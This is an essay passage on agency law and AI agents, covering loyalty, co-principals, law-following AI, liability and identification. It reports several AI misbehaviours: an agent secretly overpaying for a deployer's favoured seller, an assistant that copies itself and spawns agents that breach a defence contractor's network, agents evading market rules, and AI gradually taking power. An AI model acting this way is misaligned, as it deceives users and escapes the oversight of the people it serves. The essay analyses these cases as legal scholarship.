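A duty of loyalty would also keep the household robot in the Somalia problem at home, since it would have to work for the family. The family could not order it to break the law, because agents do not have to obey unlawful instructions. But the robot might still do lawful things that harm strangers more than they benefit the family.

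### A shopping agent with a favourite seller

Suppose Ruth asks a shopping agent for a record player costing less than $500. One seller offers it for $425 and another for $450. The agent buys the $450 one because its *deployer*, the company that offers the agent to the public, has told it to favour that seller. Ruth gets what she asked for and probably never learns that she overpaid by $25. Riedl and Desai, who give this example, point out that a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

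Whether anyone has broken it here depends on who the principal is:

- If Ruth is the principal, the deployer is her agent and the software is its tool. Taking a benefit from the seller is then a breach unless she agreed to it. A line deep in the terms of service about "partners" would probably not be enough, because it wouldn't tell her that cheaper offers might be hidden.
- If the deployer is the principal, the software is more like a salesperson in a shop. Ruth is a customer, and she has to rely on the law against misleading customers.
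- The *developer*, which trained the underlying model, usually knows nothing about the purchase and looks more like a manufacturer. But it can still affect the result. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent pays more because it learned in training to prefer sellers that oppose animal cruelty.

The first reading seems right when a company advertises the agent as shopping for its users. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to be loyal to the user within the law and to disclose whom they represent. This loyalty would be hard to combine with priority rules that put a deployer's instructions above a user's, unless the rules stop deployers from giving disloyal instructions. It could also be costly, since a free shopping agent may depend on sellers' commissions.

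A broader proposal would make AI companies *fiduciaries*, meaning that the law would hold them to a duty of loyalty. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly thought chatbots met the traditional conditions for such duties.

The European Law Institute adopted model rules for digital assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, they would require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's actions, or opt out entirely. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest. The model rules are not law. The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) expected the proposal in the last quarter of 2026.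 The proposal would then need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

The leading US case is about disclosure to the seller. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the purchases for the time being.

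The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the ruling. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon, and that the assistant was a tool, not a person. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

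This doesn't make Ruth the principal for every purpose. The judges interpreted two hacking laws at an early stage of the case and left open claims based on contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs. The result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or that its maker controlled more closely. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if Perplexity didn't act, its users did, and Amazon might pursue them instead. Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and did not decide what loyalty Perplexity owes its users.

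### One assistant for a landlord and a tenant

US law lets several people, called *co-principals*, appoint one agent. Ruth, Omar and Lena could hire someone this way to run the office heating. But an agent has to follow every lawful instruction, and nobody can set the same heating to both 23 °C and 19 °C. The rule on co-principals includes no method for choosing between conflicting instructions, so the three would need to agree on one when they hire the agent.

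An agent normally may not represent principals on opposite sides, but he can if they consent. He must then deal fairly and in good faith with each, tell each about the other, and disclose anything else that would reasonably affect their decisions. In California, an agent for both a buyer and a seller needs the informed and voluntary consent of both, according to Stimmel Law's *Agency Basic Law*, which cites a 1920 case.

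Suppose one assistant represents both Lena and her landlord in negotiating her new lease. She would pay up to $1,300 a month, and he would accept as little as $1,150. Her limit would affect his decisions, which suggests that the assistant must disclose it to him. But it is her confidential information, which the assistant may not use for his benefit. Lena and her landlord can avoid this conflict by agreeing beforehand that neither wants to know the other's limit, since the duty to disclose doesn't cover facts that a principal has chosen not to learn. The assistant would still have to keep both limits secret, and current models often fail to keep secrets in group chats.

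Fair dealing prevents the assistant from lying to Lena or hiding that it also works for the landlord. It doesn't determine the rent.

| Rent | Landlord's gain | Lena's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,150 | $0 | $150 | $150 | 0 |
| $1,225 | $75 | $75 | $150 | 5,625 |
| $1,300 | $150 | $0 | $150 | 0 |

The total gain is the same at every rent in this range, but the product of the gains is highest at $1,225. If an extra dollar matters more to Lena than to the landlord, the sum of utilities is highest at $1,150. A fair-minded human agent could defend any of several rents.

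A *trustee* manages property for other people, called beneficiaries, whose interests may conflict. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, requires a trustee to act impartially and give due regard to each beneficiary's interests. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life, and then its property goes to her children. Investments that pay a high income now but lose value would favour the widow, and ones that grow but pay no income would favour the children. The trustee can't ignore either side, but many mixes of investments are acceptable. Impartial treatment doesn't have to be equal, because the trust's terms and purposes may give one person priority.

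The trustee model suits the office heating better than the lease. A trustee uses her own judgement instead of taking orders from each beneficiary, and she could probably defend 21 °C or alternating between settings. She would find it harder to defend 19 °C every day, which gives Ruth nothing. The lease negotiation has no trust document, and Lena and the landlord each expect someone to argue for them, so separate assistants may be better there.

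An assistant may also serve both a professional and that professional's client. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, propose stating both parties' interests openly and maximising a weighted sum of them. In six of eight simulated decisions, this method led to a higher tier of service than was best for the client. Clients lost between €1,178 and €2,264, while managers gained between €3,062 and €10,381. The managers' larger gains wouldn't excuse a human agent who had promised loyalty to the client. Making the weights visible at least lets a client or supervisor object to them.

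### Trade-offs that the law removes

Kurz and colleagues apply the law before the weights. The system first discards every option that breaks a legal duty, and only then looks for the highest score among the rest:

choose *x* from A to maximise Σ wᵢuᵢ(x),

where A is the set of lawful options, and wᵢ and uᵢ are each person's weight and utility. No weight, and no number of people in favour, can bring back an option outside A.

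The contents of A depend on the country. Suppose a client hasn't given enough information for a manager to judge whether an investment suits her. As of 30 September 2026, Swiss law required the manager to warn her that he couldn't judge this. In Germany and Austria, EU rules barred him from recommending the investment.

Individual rights and discrimination law rule out some of the options open to Lena's landlord. In most US states he has to keep her home fit to live in, so he can't leave the heating broken all winter, even if the repair would be a greater burden to him than the cold would be to her. Under the US Fair Housing Act he generally can't reject a tenant because of her religion, even if forty neighbours would each prefer it. Harsanyi would have excluded the neighbours' preferences only if they came from malice. The law applies whatever their reasons, so the assistant doesn't have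 to work those out.

A system can also discriminate without anyone intending it, for example by learning to reject applicants from certain postcodes. Some US laws restrict practices with an unjustified *disparate impact* on a protected group, and European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Designers therefore have to check the system's results as well as its instructions.

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in the workshop report, include in this ban AI systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". The ban could therefore cover a system that learned by trial and error how to change what people want. But it applies only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it would probably not cover the app that gave Ruth a taste for short clips.

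### Building agents to follow the law

A system can respect these limits only if it recognises them and will refuse orders that would breach them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to. They are most concerned about governments. An official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but a merely obedient AI agent would carry it out. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy because governments and their staff often have legal immunity.

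Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models make this unnecessary because the models can read the laws themselves. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

The case for having AI follow laws instead of a company's chosen values rests partly on legitimacy. Elected legislatures pass many laws, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. This gives laws an advantage over a developer's private list of principles, though a weaker one where the government is undemocratic. O'Keefe and colleagues mean a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but not every regulation.

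Critics at the workshop pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that legislators may have written some laws expecting officials to enforce them selectively. An agent also needs a way to interpret unclear laws. It may do something absurd if it follows the exact words, but to follow the law's purpose it has to judge what matters, which brings back many of the disagreements about values that the law was supposed to settle. An agent that predicts who is likely to misuse its help might also refuse a man a request it would grant a woman, because men commit more violent crime.

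Existing law may also be the wrong standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents may come to make and enforce laws, and so could shape the rules meant to control them.

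These objections count against requiring AI agents to obey every law perfectly, but much less against requiring them to refuse to help with serious crimes. Developers have already moved in this direction. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's rule that its models must comply with applicable laws. In the EU, a draft code of practice listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should consider. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that counted some criminal conduct by a model as a critical harm, but the governor vetoed it.

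### Liability when nobody chose the weights

Suppose the office software gives Omar's requests little influence because he often presses the wrong button, and he falls ill in the heat. Nobody decided that he should count for less. That was a side effect of the noisy-choice model. Many legal wrongs depend on intention, and there may have been none in this case.

One solution is to treat deployers like employers. In US law an employer is liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some workshop participants thought a similar rule would give companies enough reason to be careful. Others doubted it, because insurers would often pay. Insurance has apparently done little to improve cybersecurity, where insurers also struggle to price the risks. It may also seem unfair to hold a user fully responsible if an AI agent commits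 a crime to carry out an innocent request.

Another solution is to judge the AI's conduct against a standard of care. Under one proposal in the workshop report, an AI acts unreasonably if its injury rate is higher than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. Suppose delivery vans average three injuries per million miles, and an AI driver causes two. The AI driver passes the test, even if everyone it injures is a cyclist because its training put too much weight on delivery times and too little on cyclists' safety. An average rate can hide the same unfairness as a sum of utilities, so the test should also consider who gets hurt.

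Courts have started to decide such cases with existing law. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about a fare, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager's suicide, a US federal court declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

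A revised EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof that they were careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Ruth recover her $25. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make some developers strictly liable when a model injures someone through conduct that would be negligent in a human.

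### Finding out which AI acted

All of these rules require someone to trace the harm to a particular system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI visits because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and none of the companies recognises the agent that approved the connection.

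Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identification, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from *thick* identification, which picks out a lasting AI agent with its own consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think thick identification is necessary because people can't fully supervise agents that make countless decisions on their own.

Arbel and colleagues propose an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the owners. The AI managers would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since a careless or disloyal agent could waste the A-corp's money and computing power. The proposal's authors expect each A-corp to behave, over time,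 like a single agent that responds to fines.

The certificates would be useful even if this prediction is wrong. The argument about fines is less certain, because it assumes that the AI systems need resources for their goals and plan far enough ahead to protect those resources. An A-corp with $10,000 would have little to lose by risking $10 million of damage, unless the law required it to hold insurance. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps could help AI systems gradually take power from people. They also expect few companies to adopt the scheme voluntarily, so it would need a legal mandate.

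### Whether AI agents should have legal duties

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties directly on AI agents. They call such an agent a *legal actor*, which has duties but need not have rights. One objection is that AI is a tool, and we blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. They reply that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it.

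Some critics at the workshop worried that this would draw attention away from the companies that build AI systems. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require a lawyer, a right of appeal and some defences. The workshop report accepts this point but suggests that AI agents would still need far fewer rights than people. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds an existing legal model in Spain, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

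A more radical proposal is to give AI agents property rights, so that agents whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. This would help only if trade remained more attractive to them than taking what they wanted.

Lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider an "electronic person" status for some robots, but this never became law. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting personhood to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal doesn't require personhood, and much of it doesn't require giving the AI legal duties either. A legislature could require companies to build agents that refuse seriously illegal orders, and fine those that don't. Giving the AI its own duties would help most where no company or user could reasonably have prevented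 the harm, but a court would still need a penalty that changed the AI's behavior.
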